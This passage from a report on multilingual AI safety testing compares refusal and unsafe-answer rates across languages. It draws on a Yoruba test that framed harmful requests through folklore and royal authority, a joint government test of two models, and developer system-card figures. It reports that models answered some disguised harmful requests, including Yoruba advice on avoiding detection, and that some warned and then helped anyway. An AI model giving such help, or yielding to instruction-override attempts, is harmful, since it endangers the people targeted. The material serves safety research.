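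The gap between English and the other languages is larger, but two features of the test probably exaggerate it. First, the English requests were blunt questions, such as how to kill someone without being caught, while the others presented the same aim through folklore, royal authority or historical drama. Faruna chose these framings to reflect how people in the region might phrase a harmful request, but as a result language and framing changed together. Second, the program that counted refusals searched for stock English phrases, so it would miss most refusals in Yoruba. Faruna does document one harmful answer in each language, including advice in Yoruba on how to avoid detection. To measure how common such answers are, someone would have to put the same framings to the model in English and have native speakers judge the replies.

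### Tests by governments and developers

The joint test that Vij and colleagues describe also measured the safeguards themselves. Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, and human annotators decided whether each answer was safe and relevant. Results in the other nine languages, including Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, were slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results for both models. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions and strongest at protecting intellectual property.

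The types of failure varied more than the failure rates. Answers that warned the user and then helped anyway, the kind that had misled the model judge, appeared in languages such as Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. Made-up or garbled text was most common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Most results come from a single run, and only a few people annotated each language.

One of the two models officially supports French, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean, and the other lists only English. If officially supported languages get more safety training, the first model should have smaller gaps in those four languages. Readers can't check this from the published results, because Vij and colleagues call the models A and B and don't disclose which is which.

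Developers' own reports tend to be more reassuring. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84% on harmful requests and an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, with minimal differences among Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. These seven languages all have plenty of training text, so the result doesn't show how the model behaves in Hausa or Igala.

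Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports capability scores for rarer languages. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% of its English score in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% and 87.0%. These figures don't measure refusal, but they help in interpreting it. A model as competent in Yoruba as Fable 5.2 is unlikely to be safe there only because it lacks the ability to give harmful help, and if it refused less in Yoruba than in English, poor understanding would be a weak explanation.

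### Why a gap can't be traced to a share

These tests can show how much Swahili data a model needs only if we know how much it was trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models, and says that output quality varies by language. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* quotes Anthropic as saying that some languages had "far more data than others", but gives no amounts.

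Without such figures, explanations are guesses. In the released Qwen3 32B, the safety cost in Chinese was almost as high as in English, but in the replication it was as low as in Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to intensive safety training in Chinese by Qwen's developer. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from the model's size or its other training.

Olmo is a partial exception, because its developer publishes the training recipe. Yoon and colleagues copied the safety part of it for their replication and describe the data as English. The lack of other languages may contribute to Olmo's gap between English and translated HarmBench prompts, which is the largest of any model tested. But if the data are all English, every other language has a share of zero, so share can't explain why Olmo 3 7B's unsafe-answer rates in those languages range from 4.1% in Welsh to 38.6%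 in Korean. The most likely explanation is how well the model knows each language.

If developers published the number of safety examples per language, researchers could compare languages within one model. They would have to allow for pretraining exposure and general ability in each language, since developers probably collect the most safety data in the languages their models already know best. They would also need many languages. With 12 languages, a correlation of 0.5 between safety data and refusal has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. With 60, the interval is about 0.3 to 0.7, or somewhat wider in practice because related languages aren't independent.

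Comparing successive releases would be more informative. Suppose a developer adds 500 Swahili refusals to the next version of a model and none in Yoruba. If unsafe answers fall by 12 points in Swahili and by 4 in Yoruba, general improvements probably account for 4 points of the Swahili drop and the new examples for the other 8, provided the two languages would otherwise have improved equally. If a later version keeps the 500 examples but doubles the rest of the data, a rise in unsafe Swahili answers would suggest that the examples' share of the data matters, while an unchanged rate would suggest that their number does. Developers could already make this comparison from their own records without disclosing any training examples.
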